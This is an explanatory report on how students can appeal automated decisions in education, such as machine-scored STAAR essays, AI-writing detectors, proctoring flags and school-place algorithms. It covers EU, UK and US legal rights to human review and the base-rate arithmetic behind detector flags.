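# Appeals against automated decisions in education: design, accessibility and human review

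## Automated decisions about students, and what an appeal is

Schools, universities, exam boards and education authorities use software to mark essays, look for cheating, assign places, work out financial aid and predict which students will leave. Some of the results are wrong, and the usual way to correct one is to ask a person to review it. In this report, an automated decision is a decision about a student that software makes, or that a person makes relying on software output. An appeal is a request for a person with the power to change a decision to reconsider it.

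### The main kinds of decision

The best-documented recent dispute is over marking. In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began using an automated engine to score written answers on the state's school tests, known as STAAR, with people reviewing about a quarter of the scores by hand. School districts can ask for a human rescore. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that they did so 64,489 times for the reading tests in spring 2026, and that human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had set 58% of those scores and people the other 42%. The agency automates scoring largely to save money and time. It estimates that scoring every essay by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, require four to five times as many scorers and delay results. A fault can also affect a batch of essays at once. In Massachusetts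 a temporary technical problem caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

Accusations of cheating often start with software too. Plagiarism checkers compare a text with other texts, while AI detectors estimate whether an AI system wrote it. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F after being accused of handing in AI-generated work, and won on appeal. An F like that counts as an automated decision if the lecturer relied on a detector, but not if the lecturer became suspicious just from reading the essay, although the student's situation is much the same either way.

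Online proctoring is the monitoring of students during exams. *Online Proctoring at Seneca*, a staff guide from the Canadian college Seneca Polytechnic, describes doing this with software and the student's own webcam. Problems arise when the software treats unusual behaviour as suspicious. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper on how automated systems should treat the public, includes a warning from the National Disabled Law Students Association that such systems were more likely to flag students with disabilities, who may need longer breaks or use screen readers and dictation software.

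New York City uses a matching algorithm to assign places in public high school programs. Families rank the programs they want, and the algorithm combines those rankings with each program's admission priorities and, where applicants tie, random numbers. Student aid also depends on automated calculations. In March 2024 the US Department of Education announced that its software had miscalculated the aid index of about 200,000 applicants because it had left out some of their asset data.

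Dropout prediction is the least visible of these uses. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described a model, adopted by many American universities, that used race directly as a predictor. It rated Black students as high risk up to four times as often as otherwise similar white students, and advisers used the scores to guide students towards or away from particular majors.

### Software that decides and software that advises

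In the New York match, no official considers the individual child. The Texas engine sets most scores without a person reading the answer. A dropout score or an AI detector only provides information, and an adviser or lecturer decides how to act on it.

When software has decided alone, the reviewer (the person who decides the appeal) may be the first human to look at the case. If the software only advised, someone has already agreed with it, so to uphold the appeal the reviewer has to overrule a colleague as well as a machine. Advice can also leave the student with no formal decision to appeal. For example, an adviser who sees a high risk score and talks a student out of physics issues no decision letter, and the student may never learn that the score existed.

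The line between automating a decision and aiding one is not sharp. A lecturer who fails every essay that a detector flags has handed the decision to the detector, whatever the university calls it. Authorities also move from one arrangement to the other. Government Technology reported that New Jersey has been moving away from having both a machine and a person evaluate each piece of student writing. Some legal rights to human review depend on which side of the line a decision falls on. The White House office avoided the problem by defining an automated system broadly enough to include any computation that helps to "make or aid decisions".

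### Appeal, complaint, contestation and recourse

A complaint is about how an institution or its staff behaved, and an apology or a change of practice may settle it. An appeal is a request to change a particular decision. A student whose exam software crashed might complain about the software and appeal against the mark, but winning the complaint would not by itself change the mark.

Researchers in machine learning distinguish contestation from recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestation as presuming that the decision may be wrong and looking for evidence that would overturn it. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision as valid and looks for what they could change to get a better one, as when a refused borrower pays off old debts and applies again. A rejected university applicant may sensibly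 want recourse, but a student wrongly accused of using AI to write her essay needs contestation, because advice on how to write less like a machine would not correct the decision.

Their formal version separates two ways in which a decision can be wrong. Suppose a school wants to know whether a student cheated. Let *y* = 1 if she did and *y* = 0 if she did not. The school cannot observe *y*, so software uses her recorded answers to estimate the probability *p* that she cheated, and the school acts if *p* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The decision is normatively incorrect if it does not match *y*, for instance if the school fails her and she did not cheat. It is epistemically incorrect if it differs from the decision the school would have made using the true probability that she cheated, given her true answers. This can happen if the model estimates badly or someone recorded her answers wrongly.

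A decision can pass the epistemic test and still be unjust to the student. If *τ* is 0.9 and the model is perfectly accurate, about one in ten of the students just above the threshold is innocent. Because the software worked as intended, a reviewer who checks only for malfunctions will reject all of these innocent students' appeals. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that a school committed to failing only students who cheated should, by its own principles, overturn such a decision if the student can bring enough evidence. They leave aside disputes about the principles themselves, such as whether a school should penalise AI use at all, or whether 0.9 is too low a threshold for an accusation. Students do raise those points in appeals, but a reviewer often has no power to act on them.

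### The stages of an appeal

An appeal has seven stages: notice, filing, evidence, review, remedy, escalation, and learning from the result. The Texas rescoring procedure illustrates them reasonably well, although the school district acts in place of the student.

Notice means telling the student that a decision has been made, what part software played in it, and how to challenge it. In Texas, the district's testing coordinators and superintendents see results first, other educators some days later, and families have an online portal. Filing means making the formal request. According to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, which gives districts their instructions, a rescore request goes through the state's testing system and must include a purchase order number, because the district owes $50 if the score does not improve. A parent who doubts a score would therefore have to persuade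 the district to request a rescore.

The evidence in a marking appeal is mostly the answer itself, which the authority already holds. A student accused of misconduct has a harder task, because she may have to find drafts and notes that show how she worked. At the review stage, a person either makes a fresh decision on the case or looks only for mistakes in the first decision. In Texas, a human scorer rescores the answer.

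The remedy is whatever changes as a result of the appeal, and it can be partial. For example, the Texas Assessment Program gives districts a window to check and correct their data. Corrections made after it closes go into later updates but not into the final reports the state uses to set schools' accountability ratings, so those reports keep the uncorrected data.

Escalation takes the dispute to someone further removed from the original decision, such as a second panel, an ombudsman or a court. Texas district leaders who went to court, partly over automated scoring, lost. In the last stage, learning, the institution uses what appeals have revealed to change the software or the rules around it for later students. Texas has made a change of this kind, though appeals may not have prompted it. Since December 2025 the state has rescored extended written answers by hand whenever a student falls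 one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Students do not have to appeal to get this review. State law does not require it until the 2027–28 school year.

### The Blueprint's list of requirements

The best-known list of what a human review procedure needs is in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. The last of its five principles concerns human alternatives, consideration and fallback, where "fallback" means a route to a person when the automated system fails or someone wants to challenge its result. The Office stated that the Blueprint was not US government policy and created no enforceable right, and the White House web version is now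 an archived record. Any binding duty on schools to reconsider decisions comes from other sources. The list is still useful because it is more specific than most statements of principle and because the Blueprint explicitly covers education. Its examples of systems within its scope include cheating detection, admissions algorithms, student monitoring and projections of student progress.

Human review should be proportionate. The more a system can affect someone's rights or opportunities, the more staff and supervision the review should have, so a flag that could lead to expulsion needs more of both than a practice quiz does. Review should also be accessible, meaning easy to find and use, whether in person, on paper or by phone. The office wanted institutions to test this with disabled users and with people who struggle with the automated system, because they may be the most likely to need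 help.

To meet the requirement of convenience, the human route should not be unreasonably burdensome "as compared to the automated system's equivalent". A student does nothing to receive a machine's score, so even a modest form, a fee and a few weeks' wait look heavy by comparison. A university could not defend them by showing that its other procedures are just as slow.

The equity requirement is also comparative, but I think comparison works less well here, because outcomes need only be equitable "when compared to those of the automated system".

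A system that already treats groups unequally sets a low standard. But the same requirement includes fair access for underserved communities, which is a stronger test.

Review should be timely, with a time limit based on what is at stake in the system. If delay would itself cause harm, a human reviewer should be available immediately or, if possible, before the harm occurs. The office's examples are voting, building access, healthcare and withheld wages. The list does not include education, but it is open-ended, and an offer of a university place can lapse within days.

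"Effective" here refers only to what happens after a reviewer decides to overrule the system. The new decision should reach every part of the system, the institution should undo the consequences of the old one, and safeguards should stop the same error from recurring. Training and assessment address whether the reviewer decides correctly. Everyone who operates the system or interprets its outputs should have regular training, including training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The institution should keep assessing whether the people involved improve the results, and a governing body should have the power to change the procedure if they don't improve them.

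The human route should also be maintained for as long as the automated system is in use. Read literally, this would not cover students who appeal in July against flags from May if their university dropped its AI detector in June.

The last item on the list is public reporting. Institutions should regularly publish the number and type of requests, any repeated requests, average and maximum waiting times, and an evaluation of how accessible the procedure is. The principle's opening summary also mentions outcomes, but the detailed list does not specify the most obvious figure, the share of appeals that succeed.

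The White House Blueprint sets further expectations for "sensitive domains", which include education, health, employment and criminal justice. It calls for narrow limits on the data that systems in these domains use, testing in the specific setting, enough access to the system's workings to allow real oversight, and human consideration before any high-risk decision. If expulsion counts as high-risk, a person should have considered the case before the student needed to appeal.

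### Appeals that exist on paper

A school can write all of these features into its policy and still correct very few mistakes. The Blueprint gives an example from a hospital, where software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and she was refused pain relief. She tracked down the explanation, but her doctors, who had the authority to override the system, were afraid to do so. How often reviewers defer to software in this way has to be tested by experiment.

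An appeal route can also fail because hardly anyone uses it. Texas districts requested 2,758 rescores for reading in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Menchaca quotes Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, who attributes the rise to greater awareness, as superintendents talked to each other and the press kept covering the subject. Between 2025 and 2026, requests tripled and corrections roughly doubled. The success rate therefore fell from around three in ten to around two in ten, but thousands more students got a higher score. Presumably many students in 2024 kept scores that a human scorer would have raised.

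More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, and rescoring changed fewer than 0.5% of all written answers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). That percentage counts only errors found in answers that someone asked to have rescored, so it cannot serve as an error rate for the rest.

A raised score does not prove that the machine was wrong. According to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, about a third of the tests that Dallas sent for rescoring received higher scores. Chief Justice Scott Brister, ruling against the districts, reasoned that written answers do not lend themselves to precise scores, so a rescore can show that a person and a machine disagree without showing which was right. That is a fair point, and it also applies to the scores that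 stayed the same. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the second scorer relied on the first score.

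## When the law requires a person to reconsider

Most students who appeal rely on their institution's own rules, but the law sometimes adds a right to have a person reconsider the decision. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, that right depends mainly on how much of the decision was automated. In the United States, the constitutional right depends on what the student stands to lose, so a public school that wants to suspend a student owes her the same hearing whether the accusation began with a teacher or with software.

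### Decisions made solely by software: the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A final exam grade or a refused university place would very likely be significant enough, and a practice quiz would not. Automated processing includes simple formulas, such as one that ranks applicants by their grades, as well as AI.

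An institution may make such a decision only if a contract with the student makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the student has given explicit consent. If the institution relies on contract or consent, the student can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, Article 22 requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect her. This leaves a gap in education, because state schools and public universities mostly act under statute. A recital (part of the regulation's explanatory preamble) lists human intervention among the safeguards for every case and adds that such decisions should not concern a child. However, recitals are not binding by themselves. Consent is also of limited use to schools, because a pupil who cannot realistically refuse has not consented freely.

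Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made the right stronger than the text suggests. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender refused a woman credit after a German credit agency had calculated a score for her. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the result, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender could not have explained the score. A university that fails students largely because of an outside company's cheating score is in much the same position as the lender.

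In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which the software had used her data. The explanation must be intelligible, so a formula alone is not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. The Court linked this right to the right to contest the decision, because a person cannot argue against a decision she does not understand. For a student whose essay was failed by software, this means learning which features of her work lowered the mark, not just that an algorithm produced it.

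In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described the article in October 2026 as a restriction on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and linked it to an €825 million fine against Uber.

### The AI Act's education rules

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and puts duties on the companies that supply those systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Annex III lists four such uses in education: deciding admission or assigning students to institutions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education suits them, and monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

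The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list, as examples of high-risk systems, software that proposes marks for tests counting towards a final grade and software that assigns children to schools by address, capacity and siblings' attendance. They exclude tutoring programs that only give feedback, and learning analytics that track students' engagement and inform teachers. Many dropout scores of the kind that steered American students away from certain majors would therefore probably not be classified as high-risk.

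Adding a person does not change the classification. The Commission reasons that the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which stays the same when a teacher approves the marks. An exemption covers systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as averaging marks a teacher has already given, but a provider cannot claim it simply by requiring human involvement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires a school or university using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell students when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. These duties apply to the first decision, and neither article entitles a student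 to have anyone reconsider it.

A student can invoke Article 86 of the AI Act herself. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the AI played and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because the decision need not be solely automated, but narrower because it gives her an explanation without a review or a hearing. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR's right to an explanation is unavailable.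 In education, that will usually mean that a teacher was genuinely involved in the decision.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the start dates through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26, begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. If a company put a marking system on the market before the new date and does not significantly change its design, the rules generally do not apply to it. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private university could therefore keep using an old system indefinitely without meeting these duties.

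It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It belongs to a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date. A student could argue that she has had the right since then, because Annex III already lists the system that marked her. Her university could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule starts to apply in December 2027. The university's reading looks stronger, and the exemption for older software supports it, because that exemption covers the whole regulation, not just the postponed chapter. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a student in the EU should base her request on the GDPR where she can, and cite Article 86 as well.

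### Is an AI detector monitoring students "during tests"?

The Commission's draft almost certainly excludes AI detectors used on coursework from this category. It requires a controlled testing situation, such as a written exam, an oral exam or another assessment supervised in real time. Plagiarism checks on homework or essays fall outside the category because students write the work unsupervised and the check happens after they hand it in. The draft does not name AI detectors, but both reasons apply equally to them.

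The same document gives the contrary argument some support. The Commission counts plagiarism as prohibited behaviour, includes monitoring that is not live, and first explains "tests" as a process that leads to an evaluation or a grade, which describes coursework too. A false accusation over a dissertation can also do more damage than one over an exam. But the Commission goes on to require supervision, and the ordinary meaning of "during tests" supports its reading.

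Some uses of a detector are harder to classify. If a university runs one on essays that students typed under supervision in an exam hall, the setting qualifies, but the system must both monitor and detect, and a program that only reads the finished text arguably does no monitoring. A marking platform might also contain a detector and lower its proposed mark when it finds suspect passages. The Commission treats linked components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision, so the platform would probably be high-risk as a marking tool, whether or not the detector alone would be.

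One exemption in the draft is hard to defend. The Commission would exempt an AI system that a human proctor uses to check an existing suspicion, on the ground that the system only improves a completed human activity. The same software would be high-risk if it flagged the student first. Yet a proctor who already suspects a student may be especially ready to accept a result that confirms the suspicion. The system in the example also compares a student's behaviour with known patterns of cheating, which looks like profiling, and the Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people.

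The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. A court could reject even the final version's interpretation of the law. If the draft's interpretation stands, a student whose coursework is flagged by a detector has no right to an explanation under Article 86, and Articles 14 and 26 do not require her university to oversee the detector. She can still rely on the GDPR, but only if the detector's score effectively decided her case.

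### The United Kingdom's new safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. A student challenging a decision from January 2026 therefore has to use the old rule.

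The trigger is still a significant decision based solely on automated processing, but the law now defines "solely" as meaning that there is no meaningful human involvement in taking the decision. The main change is from a prohibition with three exceptions to what the regulator's draft guidance, as quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, calls "a right of challenge with safeguards". An exam board no longer needs to fit a fully automated mark into one of those exceptions, but it must tell the student about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

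British students lose some protection before a decision but arguably gain some afterwards. The four safeguards apply whether the institution relied on contract, consent or statute, so they cover state schools, where Article 22 leaves a gap in the EU. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that stricter rules remain for "special category" data, which includes health information and biometric identification. Those rules would apply to an algorithm that weighs medical evidence in a request for special consideration, or to a proctoring system that recognises faces.

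The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the regulator until 30 September 2026, and the Information Commission then took over its functions (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The ICO had published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March. Wiggin, another law firm, summarises the draft's test as asking whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. The ICO proposed reading "decision" broadly, which should make it harder for a university to present a detector's verdict as mere information.

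Hogan Lovells reported that the final guidance was due in summer 2026. It seems to be late, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an advertising report dated 13 November, still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also in preparation. Schools and universities must already follow the safeguards, but the regulator may change its detailed interpretation of them.

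### The United States: a hearing before a suspension

American law gives no general right to human review of automated decisions. The oldest relevant right comes from the Constitution, which forbids the state to take away liberty or property without due process of law. *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) concerned Ohio high school students who were suspended for up to ten days without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that a state that provides public education cannot withdraw it, even for a few days, without some process. The school must tell the student what she is accused of. If she denies it, the school must explain its evidence and let her give her side, normally before removing her from school.

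The hearing can be a short conversation minutes after the incident. The Supreme Court did not require a lawyer, witnesses or cross-examination for short suspensions, though it added that longer suspensions and expulsions might need more formal procedures. A public school that suspends a student over an AI detector's score must therefore at least tell her about the score and listen to her reply. It is less certain how much the school must explain about the software. The closest ruling came in 2017, when a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim against their school district, which had rated them with a private company's secret algorithm. The teachers could lose their jobs over scores they had no way to check. A student facing expulsion could make a similar argument, although her interest is different and a court might give it less weight.

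Ordinary marks mostly fall outside this protection. A low essay score does not exclude anyone from school, and the Supreme Court held in 1978 that even a dismissal requires less process if the reasons are academic rather than disciplinary. The federal student records law, FERPA, lets parents and adult students ask for a hearing to correct an inaccurate record. They can use it to challenge a mark that was entered wrongly, but not to argue that the marker, human or machine, judged the work badly.

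*Goss* does not bind private schools and colleges because they are not part of the state. Their students rely mainly on contract, and courts ask whether the college followed the procedures in its own handbook. Some states add a duty of basic fairness. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that private universities must give students accused of misconduct notice of the charges and a meaningful opportunity to be heard, without necessarily holding a live hearing. A private student whose handbook promises an appeal to a panel can therefore have more protection than the Constitution gives public students. If the handbook is vague, the student may have very little protection.

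### Federal, Colorado and California rules on automated decisions

The nearest thing to a federal rule on appeals from AI decisions binds only federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, roughly, AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must give the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and had a year to comply. This could matter to a student if the Department of Education used AI to decide her financial aid. The memorandum doesn't apply to schools, state testing agencies or universities, and because it is an instruction to agencies, she could not easily enforce it in court.

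In 2024 Colorado passed an act covering AI that is a substantial factor in certain decisions, including those about education enrolment or opportunities. As passed, it would have required an organisation to give its reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced it. Legislators tried to rewrite the act, failed to agree, and in August 2025 postponed its start to 30 June 2026 so that they could try again. The 2024 wording is therefore unreliable without a check on what the legislature has since put in its place.

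California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision technology, and businesses that already use it must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover admission to academic programmes, the award of credentials, and suspension and expulsion. Students will be able to opt out of the technology in some cases, but a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. A separate exception covers some admissions tools. The rules apply to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, so they do not cover public schools or most universities, which are public or non-profit.

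| Regime | Trigger | What the student gets | Who falls outside | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Significant decision based solely on automated processing | Human intervention, a say, a right to contest, and an explanation | Students whose teacher was meaningfully involved; safeguards vary where a statute authorises the decision | In force |
| EU: AI Act Article 86 | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation only | Students accused by coursework detectors, on the draft guidelines | Formally applicable, but high-risk classification starts in December 2027 |
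| UK: Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention, a right to contest | Students whose teacher was meaningfully involved | In force since February 2026; final guidance apparently awaited |
| US: due process | Public school suspends or expels a student | Notice, an explanation of the evidence, a chance to reply | Private students; most disputes over marks | Settled since 1975 |
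| US: contract and fair procedure | Private institution breaks its own rules or acts unfairly | Whatever the handbook promises; in some states a basic hearing | Students with vague handbooks in states without a fairness duty | Varies by state |
| US: M-25-21 | High-impact AI at a federal agency | Timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate | Anyone challenging a school, university or state | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |
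| Colorado: 2024 act as passed | AI is a substantial factor in an education decision | Reasons, correction of data, human review if feasible | Students wanting to sue under the act themselves | Postponed for rewriting; check the current statute |
| California: privacy rules | Business replaces human judgement in admission, credentials or discipline | An opt-out, or in some cases a human appeal | Students at public and most non-profit institutions | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |

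### A mark approved at a glance

Suppose software proposes marks for 60 essays that count towards a degree. The teacher looks down the list, sees nothing surprising and approves them all, including a 48 for a student who needed 50.

Under the GDPR this is probably still a solely automated decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. This teacher has the authority and competence, but she did not read the essay, which contains the most relevant data. An appeal court in Amsterdam reasoned similarly in 2023 about Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the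 court considered their part little more than symbolic. The test in *SCHUFA*, how strongly the teacher drew on the proposed mark, leads to the same result. If the university is in the EU and relies on contract or consent, the student can insist that a person intervene and hear her objections.

She would probably succeed in the UK too, because approving a list is hard to describe as meaningful involvement in marking her essay. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* treats a decision as "solely automated" when it lacks such involvement. However, in a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that institutions apply this test inconsistently.

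California's rules contain the most concrete definition. A human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. The teacher does not meet the second requirement. But the rules would probably not help the student, because a single essay mark is not on California's list of decisions and her university is probably not a covered business. At a public university elsewhere in the United States, due process would not help her either, since nobody has excluded her, so she would have to use the university's own appeal procedure.

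The AI Act applies to the marking software however closely the teacher checks its marks. Once Article 26 applies, the university will need someone competent to oversee the system, and approving 60 marks at a glance would be poor evidence of competent oversight.

Suppose the teacher reads the student's essay with the proposed 48 in front of her, thinks about it and agrees. On any of these tests she is meaningfully involved, so the student loses the right to human intervention under both the EU and UK rules. That is reasonable if she formed her own view, since a person has then already considered the essay, but much less reasonable if the proposed mark shaped her view. The legal tests are bad at distinguishing these cases. A better test would be whether she would have noticed if the software had proposed 58 instead.

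The student usually cannot tell which of these things happened, because the evidence is in the university's records. The teacher changed none of the 60 marks, but this proves little because the software may have marked them all well. A log showing that she never opened the essay would be nearly conclusive.

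## Notice, evidence and the burden of proof

The institution usually holds most of the evidence about an automated decision, so a student's appeal depends heavily on what it tells her. She needs to know that software was involved, what the software produced, what rule the institution applied to that output, what other evidence the institution has, and how and when she must respond. A student who learns only that her essay "failed an integrity check" cannot tell whether to defend her prose, her references or her use of a grammar checker.

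### What the notice should contain

The most useful detailed standard is the July 2025 *Casework Note* on AI and academic misconduct from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales. The OIA expects a university to tell accused students in writing how they may have broken the assessment rules and why it thinks so. The university should send them all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, and give them enough notice of any meeting. The OIA also considers it good practice to say whether the university suspects the whole essay or only part of it, and what in the work raised the suspicion. The university should direct students who need help with the procedure to a students' union adviser or someone similar.

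A detector's report needs more explanation than most evidence. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. The student can respond to a share of the text by going through the suspect passages one by one, but to respond to a probability she needs to know how often the detector is wrong. The notice should therefore name the product and version, state what the score measures, and give the score at which the university opens a case.

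The student also needs to know what the rule is. Many students use grammar checkers, translation tools and synonym finders, and a general ban on "inappropriate AI use" does not tell them which of these are allowed. The OIA expects universities to make this clear for all assessed work, course by course if necessary.

The same list applies to other automated decisions, but the contents differ. A family disputing a school place needs to see the address, sibling and priority data that the algorithm used, and the child's random number if there was a tie. A student disputing an automated mark needs her answer, the mark scheme and the marks for each part. Such a record often reveals the error by itself. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that the best way to find wrong data is to show people what the institution has recorded about them.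 A mother can spot her old address on the form without understanding the matching algorithm.

### Who has to prove what

The OIA puts the burden of proof on the university, so the student does not have to disprove the accusation. The standard of proof is the balance of probability, meaning that the university must show that misconduct is more likely than not.

A panel can easily reverse this burden without meaning to if it starts from the detector's score and asks the student to account for it. A plagiarism checker points to the source that the student may have copied, and anyone can compare the two texts. Chambers and Kelley (2026) observe in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that nobody can check an AI detector's result in this way, because it has no source to point to. In *Catching the wrong students*, a July 2026 opinion piece for the Higher Education Policy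 Institute, Aformeziem wants universities to stop using detectors as their main evidence until independent tests have validated them. John Milliken, commenting on the piece, added that a student's inability to explain how a company's software works should not count against her.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose that a share π of essays are AI-written. The detector flags a share *s* of those (its detection rate) and a share *f* of the honest essays (its false positive rate). Out of *N* essays, π*N* are AI-written, and the detector flags π*sN* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are honest, and it flags (1 − π)*fN* of those. The probability *P* that a flagged essay really is AI-written is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags:

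*P* = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measurements. Each row assumes 10,000 essays and a detection rate of 80%.

| Share AI-written (π) | False positive rate (*f*) | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

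In the second row, a flag by itself makes AI use more likely than not. A panel could therefore apply the balance of probability correctly to every flagged essay, find against all 1,250 students, and be wrong about 450 of them. This supports the OIA's requirement that universities consider a range of evidence and understand the limits of the software.

The table also shows why the error rate reported by a detector's maker cannot settle a case. With the same 1% error rate, a flag has a 90% chance of being correct if one essay in ten is AI-written, but only a 62% chance if one in fifty is. No university knows precisely what share of its own essays is AI-written (π).

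The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student submits. If she writes 20 honest essays during her degree and *f* is 1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student's style stays much the same from one essay to the next. Most students would then have a risk below 18%, but a few whose natural style resembles AI text would have a much higher one, and a second flag against them would add little evidence of AI use to the first.

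### Measured error rates

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell summarises. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to 11.6%. With a false positive rate of 61.3% and the other inputs from the first row of the table, a flag would be right only about 13% of the time.

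Recent results for leading commercial detectors are far better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But they counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence. A university that also acts on GPTZero's "mixed" label, or on less confident results, cannot assume the same error rate.

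The same study suggests that 10% may be much too low a value for π in some settings. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme had forbidden AI.

Other detectors are still very bad. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available ones on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. If a detector flags everything, a university learns nothing from a flag, since *P* is then just π. The study also compared each manuscript with its professionally edited version. Human editing lowered the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. A student who pays a proofreader, within the rules, may therefore raise or lower her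 risk of being wrongly flagged without knowing which. The study did not compare native with non-native authors, so it does not measure bias between them.

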